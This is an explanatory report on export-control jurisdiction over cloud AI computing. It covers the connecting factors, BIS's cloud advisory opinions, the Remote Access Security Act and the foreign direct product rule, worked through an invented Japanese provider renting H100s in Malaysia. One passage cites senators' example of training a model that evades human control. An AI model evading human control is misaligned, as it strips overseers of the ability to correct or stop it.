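# Which state's export law governs a cloud service that spans several countries

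## Why can several states claim the same cloud service?

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. States apply them to weapons and to dual-use items, which are civilian products with military value. Since October 2022 the United States has also applied them to the chips used to train and run the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, mainly to keep them from companies in China.

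Export law developed around physical goods that are shipped. A cloud customer instead uses a chip over a network, and the chip stays where it is. That chip may be in one country, belong to a company from a second, have a design from a third and be used by a customer from a fourth. Each government can find grounds to apply its own export law to the service.

### What the customer rents

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is the rental of raw computing power over a network. The provider buys servers full of AI chips, installs them in a data centre and supplies the power, cooling and network connections. A customer opens an account, chooses the type and number of chips and receives login credentials. It then sends its own program and data to the machines, such as the code to train a language model and the text to train it on. The chips run the program, for weeks if necessary, and the customer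 downloads the result, in this case a trained model. The provider keeps the chips throughout and can rent them to someone else the same day the rental ends.

Data and code cross the border in one direction, and results cross it in the other. The hardware crossed earlier, when the provider had it shipped, possibly before the customer had opened an account. The customer uses a chip over a network without ever taking possession of it, an arrangement usually called remote access.

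Several companies can jointly provide one cloud service. One may own the building, another the chips, and a third may run the machines. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a study of data centres outside the United States, focuses on the operator, meaning the company that runs the centre or sells the cloud service. It does so because an operator can keep records, check an AI company's claims about its use of computing power, and enforce a government's rules on its customers.

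### The four connecting factors

A connecting factor is a fact that ties a cloud service to a state and gives that state a basis for claiming to regulate it. Richardson and colleagues name three governments that may assert overlapping claims over one data centre: those of the country where it stands, the country where its operator has its headquarters, and the country whose users keep data there. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu take the standpoint of a government that wants control over AI hardware, and ask how much of it is on the country's territory and what nationality the data centres' owners and the chip vendors have. The two lists overlap, and together they give the four factors that matter for export law: the data centre's location, the provider's nationality, the chips' origin, and the customer's location or headquarters.

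A cloud service's provider, chips and customer can each be in a different country. In the example service, an invented case, a Japanese provider owns 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a type built for AI work in data centres. The chips are in Malaysia, and the provider rents them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company.

| Connecting factor | Fact in the example service | State | What would change it |
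|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre's location | The chips stand in Malaysia | Malaysia (the host state) | Shipping the hardware elsewhere, which is itself an export |
| Provider's nationality | A Japanese company owns the chips | Japan (the provider's home state) | A sale of the chips or of the company |
| Chips' origin | Nvidia, a US company, designed them | United States | Replacing them with another vendor's chips |
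| Customer's location | The subsidiary that signs the contract is in Singapore | Singapore | Signing through a subsidiary in another country |
| Customer's headquarters | The ultimate parent is in Shanghai | China | A change of control over the whole group |

Four factors point to five states here because the customer is in one state and its headquarters is in another. Other states may also have a claim. Factories in Taiwan make the vast majority of the chips in the big public clouds, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, so the hardware in Malaysia was probably first subject to Taiwanese export law. A provider can also have its headquarters in one country and its legal seat in another.

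A state that bases its claim on the customer's location relies on a fact the customer can change with some paperwork, whereas a claim based on the chips' origin still holds after every resale and change of tenant. US law relies heavily on origin, and its foreign direct product rule covers even chips made abroad because of the US technology used to make them. Since 19 November 2026, US law has also required a licence for chips bound for data centres that serve Chinese-headquartered customers on a large scale, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

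### Export, reexport and in-country transfer

Most of the vocabulary comes from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules on dual-use exports that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. An item that these rules cover is "subject to the EAR" and remains so wherever it goes.

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* first defines an export as an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". It then covers cases in which nothing leaves the country. For example, a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in a Texas office has also made an export, which practitioners call a deemed export. The drafters chose to extend the term beyond freight for specific things that they listed.

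A reexport is a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country. If the example service's chips travelled from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia, the shipment would be an export under Taiwanese law and a reexport under US law. If the Japanese provider later sold the servers to a Malaysian company and they stayed in Malaysia, the sale would be an in-country transfer under US law.

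Economists use the word "export" more loosely. When the World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87 per cent of global cloud computing exports, it is counting services sold to foreigners, and such a sale may not be an export under the EAR. A country can therefore sell a great deal of computing power abroad while its export-control authority licenses very little of that trade.

### Why no rule picks a single law

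International contract disputes work differently. If the Singapore subsidiary stopped paying its bills, a court would first decide which country's contract law governed the dispute. It would usually respect the choice written into the contract, and it would apply that one law even if it was foreign. Private law has a body of rules for choosing which country's law applies.

Export control is public law. It governs what a state permits, and that state's own officials administer it. The US agency BIS, for example, does not decide whether a transaction satisfies Japanese law. Each authority considers only whether its own statute covers the transaction, and no higher body decides which statute prevails. Two authorities can therefore both conclude that their statutes apply, or both conclude that they do not.

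Under BIS's *§ 734.12 Effect on foreign laws and regulations*, part of the EAR, a person who has met every US requirement must still obey applicable foreign laws, and vice versa. Because the provision is US law, it neither creates nor cancels duties under Malaysian or Japanese law. But the same reasoning applies to any state that administers its own controls, unless it has chosen to recognise another state's licence.

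The provider must therefore meet the requirements of every state whose law applies. If only the United States, among the five states in the example, required a licence for some step in the arrangement, the provider would need one licence. If Japan also required one, the provider would need two, and a quick US approval would not shorten the wait for Japan's. A refusal by either state would make the step unlawful under that state's law, so in practice the strictest applicable law sets the limit.

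If none of the five laws covers a rental, the provider needs no licence, however sensitive the customer's project may be. A connecting factor gives a state a basis for legislating, but the state may not have used it, so five states can have a possible claim without any of them having made one.

A governing-law clause does not change which states' export laws apply. The Japanese provider and its customer can agree that Singapore law governs their contract, and a court will then interpret the contract under Singapore law. They can also agree on who applies for licences and who bears the loss if an authority refuses one. But they cannot waive a licence requirement, because the state that imposed it is not a party to the contract. If they could, any exporter could avoid export controls by choosing the law of a country that has none.

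A state can also have a legal claim without having control. Richardson and colleagues point out that whether a government can restrict the use of the machines depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. Malaysia can send inspectors to the building. The United States needs Malaysian consent to do so, but it can threaten to block the provider's next order of chips. Singapore can reach the subsidiary, but not the building or the chips.

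### How often the factors point to different states

A few cloud companies from the United States and China run data centres all over the world. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) describes an industry with large economies of scale, in which three US companies hold roughly 70 per cent of the market for on-demand cloud infrastructure and three Chinese companies hold much of the rest. These companies build abroad because customers want data centres nearby, since distance slows the connection, and because some governments require certain data to stay in the country.

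Hawkins and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on AI hardware. They studied nine providers with about 70 per cent of the global market: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. They used the companies' websites and customer interfaces to record which AI chips a customer could rent in each cloud region (a cluster of large, interconnected data centres). According to ITPro, 132 of the 225 regions had AI chips. Those 132 were spread across 33 countries, with 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union.

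According to a New York Times article based on the same research, which the NZ Herald republished in 2025, US companies ran 87 of the 132 hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Of the US-run hubs, 63 were outside the United States, and 19 of the Chinese-run hubs were outside China. For at least 82 of the 132 hubs, or 62 per cent, the data centre was therefore in one state and the provider was from another.

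The chips often give a third state a claim. Of the 19 Chinese-run hubs abroad, 16 used Nvidia hardware, which Chinese firms had been able to buy before the US restrictions. The country totals show that at most two of those 16 were in the United States, so at least 14 involved a Chinese company renting out American-designed chips in a third country. The example service differs from these mainly in having a Japanese owner.

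These counts are a poor measure of how much computing power is at stake. According to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which presents the method, they show which types of chip are available at a location but not how many. A region with a few hundred chips therefore counts as much as one with many thousands. The counts also leave out smaller providers, probably including the Japanese company in the example.

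An earlier census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues covers ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. In October 2023 they found 526 availability zones, each roughly one to three large data centres, belonging to the six big US and Chinese providers. Of these, 316 were outside both the United States and mainland China, with 219 belonging to US companies and 97 to Chinese ones. All the zones in Malaysia belonged to Chinese companies. They treated Hong Kong as a third territory, but US export law treats it as part of China, so somewhat fewer Chinese zones would count as abroad under that law.

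Richardson and colleagues come closer to measuring size. They searched public sources country by country until the third quarter of 2024 and found 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, using investment value as a proxy for computing capacity. US companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent of the value, so they tend to run the large sites. Among projects reported to involve AI, they operated 56 per cent of the value. Chinese operators had 5 per cent of the total value, probably an underestimate because China publishes so little. The researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36 per cent of the total, so the US share is uncertain and could well be higher.

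All this concerns hardware outside the United States, but almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were inside it as of May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. When a US company rents out Nvidia chips in Virginia, the location, the provider and the chips all give the United States a claim, and only the customer can bring in another state. Counts of hubs therefore overstate how much of the world's computing power has a divided legal position, because they give a small site abroad the same weight as a huge one in Virginia.

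None of these studies reports how often the customer comes from another country. Researchers can find a data centre's location and chip types on the provider's website, but providers do not publish lists of their customers or say where those customers' parent companies are headquartered.

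## Is renting out computing power an export?

US law does not treat renting out computing power as an export, and BIS has taken this position since January 2009. The EAR cover the movement of items, and a rental does not move any chips. BIS has since restricted remote use without calling it an export, mostly by placing conditions on the hardware before it reaches the data centre. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS license remote access itself.

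### The advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

An advisory opinion is a letter in which BIS explains how the EAR apply to facts an inquirer has described. In October 2008 an inquirer asked about companies that let customers run programs on the companies' machines over the internet. The companies could not see which application a customer was running, and the work was spread over many connected computers.

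In its reply of 13 January 2009, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. If the provider also gives a foreign customer controlled software, or an unpublished manual on how to use the system, the EAR apply to the software or manual but still not to the computing time.

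If a customer abroad uses a US data centre to produce controlled technical data and then downloads it, the data has left the country, so somebody may have needed a licence. BIS reasoned that the customer is the responsible party because the customer gets the main benefit of the download, and that the provider is not the exporter unless it acts as the customer's agent. Lawyers often shorten this to "the user is the exporter". But the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States, and BIS noted in the same letter that a user abroad therefore "cannot be the exporter" either. It did not explain who would then have to apply for the licence.

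BIS added that the provider has no duty to ask about a customer's nationality, because the service is outside the EAR. But BIS also pointed to a rule on US persons, roughly American citizens, residents and companies. They need a licence for any service they know will directly assist chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or missiles in certain countries. Being aware of a high probability that it will do so counts as knowing. An American cloud company could therefore break this rule by renting out machines. The Japanese provider in the example service is not a US person, although any Americans on its staff are.

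A less famous passage of the letter, which matters more today, concerns computers that had left the United States under a licence exception barring nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, in person or over a network. BIS confirmed that this condition stays with the computer even when a new owner uses it for a service that the EAR do not cover. It then excused cloud providers whose customers' work moved among so many machines that nobody could tell who was using which. That excuse fits a modern AI cluster badly, because the provider can identify which machines a customer is using when that customer reserves 1,000 H100s for six weeks.

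The second letter, dated 11 January 2011 and listed in BIS's *Advisory Opinions* as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports", deals with foreign IT staff who work for a cloud company in the United States and can see customers' controlled data. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), BIS decided that the cloud company needs no deemed export licence for them because it is not the exporter of its customers' data. In Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), the lawyer Clif Burns was unimpressed and saw "no clear victor" in BIS's second battle with the cloud. One difficulty is that the cloud company hires the staff and gives them access, while the customer may not know they exist.

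The third letter, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), extended the reasoning to applications that the user runs on the provider's server and never downloads. BIS found no export of software, since the foreign user sends data to the server and receives processed data back. It reached the same result for foreign government users and for encryption software that they would otherwise need a licence to obtain. Latham & Watkins credit the letter with letting the online software industry grow without treating every customer session as a possible export.

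These letters have a narrower basis than their influence suggests. The EAR did not directly address cloud computing, and as of 2013 no other major US export agency had issued formal guidance on it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013). Each letter covers only the facts in the inquiry, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. All three letters also concern providers' duties. Under a rule BIS added for users in 2016, a company can send or store unclassified technology abroad without exporting it if it encrypts the data end to end and does not deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo. An export takes place only when the company gives someone abroad the means to read the data.

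### How BIS reached remote users anyway

The 2009 position had few consequences while the rented machines were ordinary servers. After the chip controls of October 2022, a Chinese company that could no longer buy an H100 could still rent one in Malaysia or Virginia. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, cites reports that Chinese customers may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. IAPS calculates in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that this would raise China's total access to advanced AI computing power by about 60 per cent.

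BIS first responded under the second Trump administration on 13 May 2025, with guidance on using advanced chips to train AI models for military or weapons purposes. The guidance relied on the end-use controls in Part 744 of the EAR, which impose licence requirements based on what an item will be used for. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* describes the guidance as a notice that such training could trigger these controls. A supplier that knows a cloud company will use its chips to train a weapons model for a Chinese customer may therefore need a licence to ship them, even to a country for which it would otherwise need none.

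The guidance created no new prohibition. A Chinese trade expert wrote in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert* that it was not formal law but carried strong implications for enforcement. The guidance is weak because it depends on what providers know about how customers use their machines. The provider in the 2009 letter could not see what its customers were running. A provider that rents out bare machines today may not know whether a language model is meant for a shopping website or an army, and the provider's own suppliers know even less.

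In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed controls on sales to China. Exporters may now ask for case-by-case review of sales to China and Macau of Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. Previously BIS presumed that it would refuse such sales. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory bandwidth. TPP is the EAR's measure of a chip's computing power, roughly its operations per second in trillions multiplied by the bit length of each operation.

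To get that review, the exporter has to collect promises from the buyer about people who will never touch the chips:

- The buyer must screen its customers and keep out military users, weapons programmes and companies on certain US blacklists, including those who would connect remotely.
- The exporter must give BIS a list of intended IaaS users located in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or with an ultimate parent there.
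- A buyer that rents out the chips must not pass on the weights of a model trained on them (the numbers that make up the finished model) to anyone the application did not name, unless BIS agrees.
- It must also not give the barred parties remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

This is the technique of the old licence exception, with much more detail. BIS uses its power over the sale of the chip to obtain commitments about later rentals, and even about the models developed through them, without claiming that the rental is an export.

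The terms apply only to chips exported from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Shanghai company that wants H200s for a data centre in China can therefore get case-by-case review, while its Singapore subsidiary still faces a presumption of refusal for the same chips. The Japanese provider that buys chips for Malaysia does not have to make the promises they require.

The November 2026 rule on data centres with Chinese-headquartered customers is an end-use control. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule materially narrows the 2009 position without entirely overturning it. The licence requirement still applies to the export, reexport or in-country transfer of chips.

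### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the source of most of BIS's powers. It would add "remote access" to the activities that BIS may license, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The House of Representatives passed an early version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced the bill in April 2025 as H.R. 2683. It cleared the Foreign Affairs Committee by 51 votes to 0 and the full House by 369 to 22 in January 2026.

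Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced their own version, S. 3519, in December 2025. The bills share a name and a purpose, but the House text (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026) differs greatly from the Senate text (U.S. Senate, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

| | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate text (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Covered user | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and other persons tied to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea |
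| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Services | Any network connection, including the internet or a cloud service | IaaS only |
| User's location | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| Finding by the Commerce Secretary | Use of the item "could pose a serious risk" | Use of the item "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
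| Duration | Permanent | 10 years |

The House and Senate texts define the covered user differently. Both cover the Singapore subsidiary in the example service, the House text because the subsidiary is a foreign person and the Senate text because its ultimate parent is in Shanghai. Only the House text would cover a German university that rented the same chips. In the House debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner described the bill as covering persons of concern from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but that limit is in the Senate text, not the House text he was voting on.

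The difference in the items covered is just as wide. The Commerce Control List sets out technical specifications for sensitive goods, software and technology, including advanced AI chips. Most ordinary commercial products are not on it, but the EAR still cover them if they are American. The 2024 bill covered only items on the list, as the text published by the U.S. Congress shows, so the House has since widened its own proposal.

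The phrase "has demonstrated" in the Senate text could be the tightest limit of all because, read strictly, it would require evidence of harm that has already happened. The senators' examples include training a model that makes biological weapons easier to build or one that evades human control, and a government would want to act before either had happened. The text could also be read more loosely, so that one customer's misuse of a type of chip would justify controls on all customers for that type, and it does not make clear which reading is right.

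Both versions also exclude users who are in the same place as the item. If that means the same building, almost every cloud customer is covered. If it means the same country, a Shanghai company could avoid coverage by sending its engineers to Kuala Lumpur to log in to Malaysian servers from a hotel.

### Is the Senate version too narrow?

IAPS thinks renting out computing power is an export, mainly because of its definition of a cloud service. The Senate text covers only infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which the US standards agency NIST distinguishes from two other kinds of cloud service. In platform as a service (PaaS), the provider manages the basic software as well as the machines, and the customer brings its own program and data. Software as a service (SaaS) is a finished application used over the network.

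A Shanghai company could therefore stop renting machines and upload its training data to a managed service that assigns the chips automatically. The same chips would train the same model, but the law would not apply. IAPS recommends that the Senate extend coverage to platform as a service (PaaS), including managed machine-learning services, while still covering only listed items.

This seems right, because the chip controls are meant to limit who gets computing power, and how much of the software the customer manages has little to do with that. But the wording IAPS proposes would include services that let a customer "operate" an AI model as well as train one. That comes close to covering the finished chatbots and coding tools that IAPS treats as a separate question.

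If the law extended to SaaS, as the House text appears to, BIS could control foreigners' access to American AI models as well as to chips. IAPS does not object to this in principle, but it wants Congress to set the limits deliberately.

### The arguments over the bill

Supporters argue for consistency. Representative Bill Huizenga told the House that if you can't buy a chip, you shouldn't be able to rent it either. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) calls the present law a dangerous loophole. Senator Ron Wyden, in a statement from Senator McCormick's office (2025), argued that foreign countries should not be able to get around a ban by logging in to a server.

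The consistency argument is strong but incomplete, because a provider can end a rental at any time but can't recover a chip that has reached Shanghai. That difference matters for security, and a government could reasonably treat rentals and sales differently because of it. But it can't easily defend forbidding sales while entirely ignoring rentals at the volumes that IAPS cites.

Nobody spoke against the bill in the House debate, and most objections from outside concern its breadth. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* accepts that remote-access limits would probably slow foreign adversaries, but expects them to limit AI development in the United States too. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* points out that cloud companies have built their compliance systems for nearly twenty years on the understanding that computing power is not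 an export. Latham & Watkins note that the House text would give BIS power over a much wider range of technology than AI chips. Neither bill imposes a licence requirement by itself, so how BIS would use that power is unknown. BIS would first have to write regulations, and keep Congress informed as it did so.

In June 2026 two members of the House introduced a milder proposal, the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill would help providers that want to cooperate, but it would not require others to report.

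As far as the public record shows, the Remote Access Security Act had not become law by early December 2026. Its last known step is referral to the Senate Banking Committee, according to congress.wiki's *Remote Access Security Act*, an unofficial tracker. The annual defence bill often includes measures that cannot pass alone, and in July there was a move to add three export-control measures on China to it. The Remote Access Security Act does not appear to be among them, since *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) lists the AI Overwatch, MATCH and Chip Security Acts.

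### What could BIS do without the bill?

The bill's supporters disagree about what current law allows. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, says that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model on chips over a network. Representative Gabe Amo told the House, more cautiously, that existing law does not explicitly cover remote access. IAPS attributes the gap to BIS's own interpretation, which BIS could in principle change.

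ECRA gives the government power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction, and over certain activities of US persons. BIS described its authority in much the same way in the January 2026 rule, and also cited a clause that allows any other action necessary to carry out the statute. These powers are enough to support most of what BIS has done so far. If it can refuse to license a shipment of chips, it can also make approval depend on who will use them and require a licence because of what they will be used for.

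Requiring a license for the rental itself would be harder to justify. BIS could withdraw its advisory opinions, which are only its own letters, but a new interpretation would still have to fit the words of the statute. A chip that stays in Malaysia has been neither exported nor reexported. BIS's best argument would be that the rental is an in-country transfer, since a change of end use is enough to make one. Suppose the Japanese provider rents its chips to a bank in Osaka in March and to the Shanghai company in April to train a model. BIS could argue that the end use has changed. The provider could answer that it is still the end user, that it still uses the chips to run a cloud service, and that BIS has treated the customer as the buyer of a service since 2009.

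BIS moved towards the first reading in November 2026, when it applied its new control to data centres that change their use after the chips have arrived. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable.

The Commerce Department has also tried to apply its existing powers to AI models. IAPS reports that the Commerce Secretary sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export or transfer two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on controls against military-intelligence users and referred to sending or taking a model out of the United States. It is unclear whether that includes a foreigner typing questions into a model on an American server, and the 2014 opinion suggests it does not. Anthropic shut off access anyway. A company that depends on the government's goodwill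 may comply with a legally doubtful order rather than challenge it in court.

A company that sued BIS would probably lose. *Out of Control*, an article about the foreign direct product rule, says that claims that BIS has exceeded its statute are unlikely to succeed because US courts defer to the executive on national security. A company challenging controls on remote access would have one unusual advantage, because it could quote the bill's sponsors saying that BIS lacks the power to impose them.

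The bill would still go beyond BIS's November rule, and its largest addition concerns chips inside the United States. The rule applies only when a chip is exported or undergoes an in-country transfer, which can only happen abroad. Neither happens when a Shanghai company rents H100s in Virginia. Under either version of the bill, BIS could require a licence for the rental itself. It could also require one for renting chips that reached a foreign data centre years ago, without having to show a transfer, and it could penalise the customer as well as the provider.

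The Senate version would grant BIS power over remote access for ten years, for IaaS alone and only after a demonstrated risk. If it passes, companies will argue that Congress meant BIS to have no wider power over remote access. BIS might then find it harder to defend the broader readings of its authority that it has already begun to use.

Neither version of the bill would extend US jurisdiction to hardware it doesn't already cover. Latham & Watkins equate the bill's phrase "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" with "subject to the EAR". BIS could therefore require a license for access to the 1,000 chips in Malaysia only if the EAR already cover them, which they may do even if the chips have never been in the United States.

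## How does US law follow a chip that was never in the United States?

US export rules apply to an item only if it is "subject to the EAR", and a chip can have that status without entering the United States. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (Part 734 of the EAR) sets out the grounds for that status. If a company's item and activities fall under none of them, the company has no obligations under the EAR.

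An item that is subject to the EAR is under BIS's jurisdiction, but it does not necessarily need a licence. Other parts of the EAR determine whether a particular shipment, sale or use requires one, so the same chip may need a licence for Malaysia but not for Japan. The first question for the 1,000 H100s in the example service is therefore whether BIS has jurisdiction over them.

### The grounds for US jurisdiction

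An item can become subject to the EAR in any of these ways:

- It is in the United States, even if it is only passing through on its way from one foreign country to another.
- It is of US origin, in which case the EAR cover it wherever it is.
- It is foreign-made, but controlled US parts or software make up more than a set share of its value.
- It is foreign-made, but its maker used certain US technology, software or equipment to produce it. This is the foreign direct product rule (FDPR).

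A US company designed the H100, but a factory in Taiwan makes it, so for these purposes it is a foreign-made item. If a chip passed through a warehouse in Los Angeles, it would be subject to the EAR while it was there, and sending it on would be an export. As the rule is worded, though, its time in the United States would no longer count once it was abroad again, and BIS would need another basis for controlling it.

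### The de minimis rule

The de minimis rule exempts a foreign-made item from US jurisdiction if its controlled US content is small enough. The limit is 25 per cent of the item's value for most destinations and 10 per cent for a few embargoed countries. Content is "controlled" if it would need a US licence for the item's destination, so the same product's percentage of controlled content can vary by destination.

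Suppose a Japanese company builds a server worth $200,000, including $40,000 of US components that would need a licence for both Malaysia and Iran. Those components make up 20 per cent of the server's value, which is below the limit for Malaysia but above the limit for Iran. The company does this calculation itself.

When a foreign-made item is a physical product, the calculation of its US share includes US parts and bundled software but not US technology. This excludes Nvidia's design, the most valuable American contribution to an H100. If a Taiwanese factory makes the chip and packages it with South Korean memory, the US share could be close to zero.

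Some products have no de minimis level, including certain powerful computers that contain controlled US semiconductors and are bound for certain countries. Under the November 2026 rule, according to Morrison Foerster, a company also cannot rely on the de minimis rule for US-origin chips inside a foreign-made machine if it knows the chips are going to a data centre covered by the new end-use control.

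The FDPR is a separate ground for jurisdiction, so it can also apply to a product with a low US share. A product with a US share of 3 per cent may still be subject to the EAR because of the machines in the factory that made it.

### How the advanced-computing rule works

The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) is a family of rules in section 734.9 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Each combines a test of the product with a test of its destination, recipient or intended use. Paragraph (h), the advanced-computing FDPR, is the version written for AI chips.

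Its product test requires an item to be on a short list and to have a specified link to US technology.

The main EAR classification codes on the list are 3A090, for high-performance chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. Related codes ending in ".z" cover products classified elsewhere that have the same kind of computing power. In October 2023 BIS set the main threshold for 3A090 at a TPP of 4,800. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,980 × 8), more than three times the threshold.

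A chip can have the required link to US technology in two ways. One is by being the "direct product" of technology or software that is subject to the EAR and has one of the listed codes. BIS's *Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a direct product as the immediate product of using that technology or software. A chip made from controlled US design files fits this definition.

The other way a chip can qualify is through the factory that made it. The chip qualifies if it comes from a foreign plant, or from a "major component" of one, that is itself the direct product of listed US technology or software. A major component is equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. This test covers an extra step, in which US technology is used to produce a machine that then produces the chip. The machine need not be made in the United States. An etching machine that a US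 toolmaker designs with listed technology and assembles in Singapore still counts.

Unlike the de minimis rule, the factory test has no minimum share. An advanced chip passes through hundreds of steps on many kinds of machine, and as the rule is worded, one essential machine of the right kind is enough to bring the chip under it. The lack of a minimum gives the rule most of its reach, because a manufacturer would have to replace every such machine to avoid it.

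The destination test requires "knowledge" that the item is "destined to any location worldwide". Every shipment meets that condition, so in practice coverage depends on the product test. The same paragraph covers a chip that will be built into another product, wherever that product is going, unless the product is EAR99, the EAR's category for items under US jurisdiction that are not on the Commerce Control List.

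The paragraph also covers certain chip-production technology developed by companies headquartered in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. This group is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, and it includes China. If a Shanghai chip designer uses listed US software to create files for a foreign factory, those files may be subject to the EAR.

A factory may not know how powerful a customer's chip will be or what it is for. So when a chip manufacturer or packaging company wants to ship certain advanced logic chips, BIS presumes that they are in the top category, 3A090.a, and designed or marketed for data centres. BIS (2026) describes three ways to rebut this presumption, which depend on BIS having approved the designer or the packaging company, or on the designer meeting set criteria. The November rule narrowed those options for some designers, depending on where they or their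 ultimate parent companies are.

### The H100s in Malaysia

The H100s in the example service meet the product test. They are on the list because of their performance, and the Taiwanese factory makes them using Nvidia's design files, which are controlled US technology, and essential machines from US toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. Either the design files or the machines would be enough of a US link. The chips also meet the destination test, because any location counts, including Malaysia. They are therefore subject to the EAR even if they went straight from Taiwan to Malaysia.

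The servers that house the chips are separate items, and each needs its own analysis. A server built to run H100s is also on the list, and its maker will normally have used listed US technology to design or produce it.

Whether the shipment needs a licence depends on its date and its recipient. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, in which somebody passes the chips on to a forbidden buyer. Chips for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the shipper reports the transaction.

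The Japanese provider would therefore need a US licence to bring another 1,000 H100s from Taiwan to Malaysia today. A US cloud company operating in Malaysia could receive identical chips there without one, as long as no other control applied. If the Japanese provider sent its chips to Osaka instead, they would still be subject to the EAR, but the destination alone would not make a licence necessary.

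### A chip with no American designer

Suppose a company in Tokyo designs an AI chip with a TPP of 10,000. A South Korean factory makes the chip, and it goes directly to Malaysia. It contains no US parts, and no US company has owned it or worked on the design.

The chip has never been in the United States, is not of US origin, and contains no controlled US content. But its performance puts it on the list in paragraph (h), so whether US law applies to it depends on how the two companies made it.

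The designers in Tokyo probably used US design software. It is arguable whether that makes the chip a direct product of the software, because the software directly produces only a design file, which the factory later uses to make the chip. The factory test avoids this argument. If one essential machine in the Korean factory is the direct product of listed US technology, the chip is subject to the EAR. The shipment to Malaysia then needs a US licence, in addition to any permission South Korean law requires.

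The Tokyo company could avoid paragraph (h) by designing a much slower chip. A chip with a TPP of 1,000 would not be on the list, so the origin of the factory's machines would not matter under paragraph (h), though it could still matter under other versions of the FDPR.

The US claim over the Tokyo chip is based only on someone else's production equipment. That connection to the United States is much weaker than an Nvidia chip's, but the EAR treat both chips alike. The EAR do not settle whether international law accepts such a claim.

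### The supercomputer and Entity List versions

Two other versions of the FDPR often come up in discussions of AI chips. Both cover a wider range of products than paragraph (h) but apply in narrower circumstances.

The supercomputer version concerns machines in China or Macau. The Entity List version concerns companies on a US blacklist of foreign organisations whose suppliers need licences. Some entries have numbered footnotes, which bring foreign-made products under US jurisdiction when the listed company is involved. Footnotes 1 and 4 are relevant to chips. Footnote 5 covers chip-making equipment, as does another FDPR from which BIS exempts some allied states.

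| Version | Products covered | What else must be true | Does it cover the H100s in Malaysia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced computing, 734.9(h) | Listed high-performance chips, computers and related technology | The item is going anywhere in the world | Yes |
| Supercomputer, 734.9(i) | Any item with the required link to US technology | The item is for a supercomputer in China or Macau, or for its parts | No, because the data centre is in Malaysia |
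| Entity List, 734.9(e), footnotes 1 and 4 | Any item with the required link to US technology | A listed company is a party to the transaction, or the item will go into something it makes or orders | Only if a listed company is involved in one of these ways |

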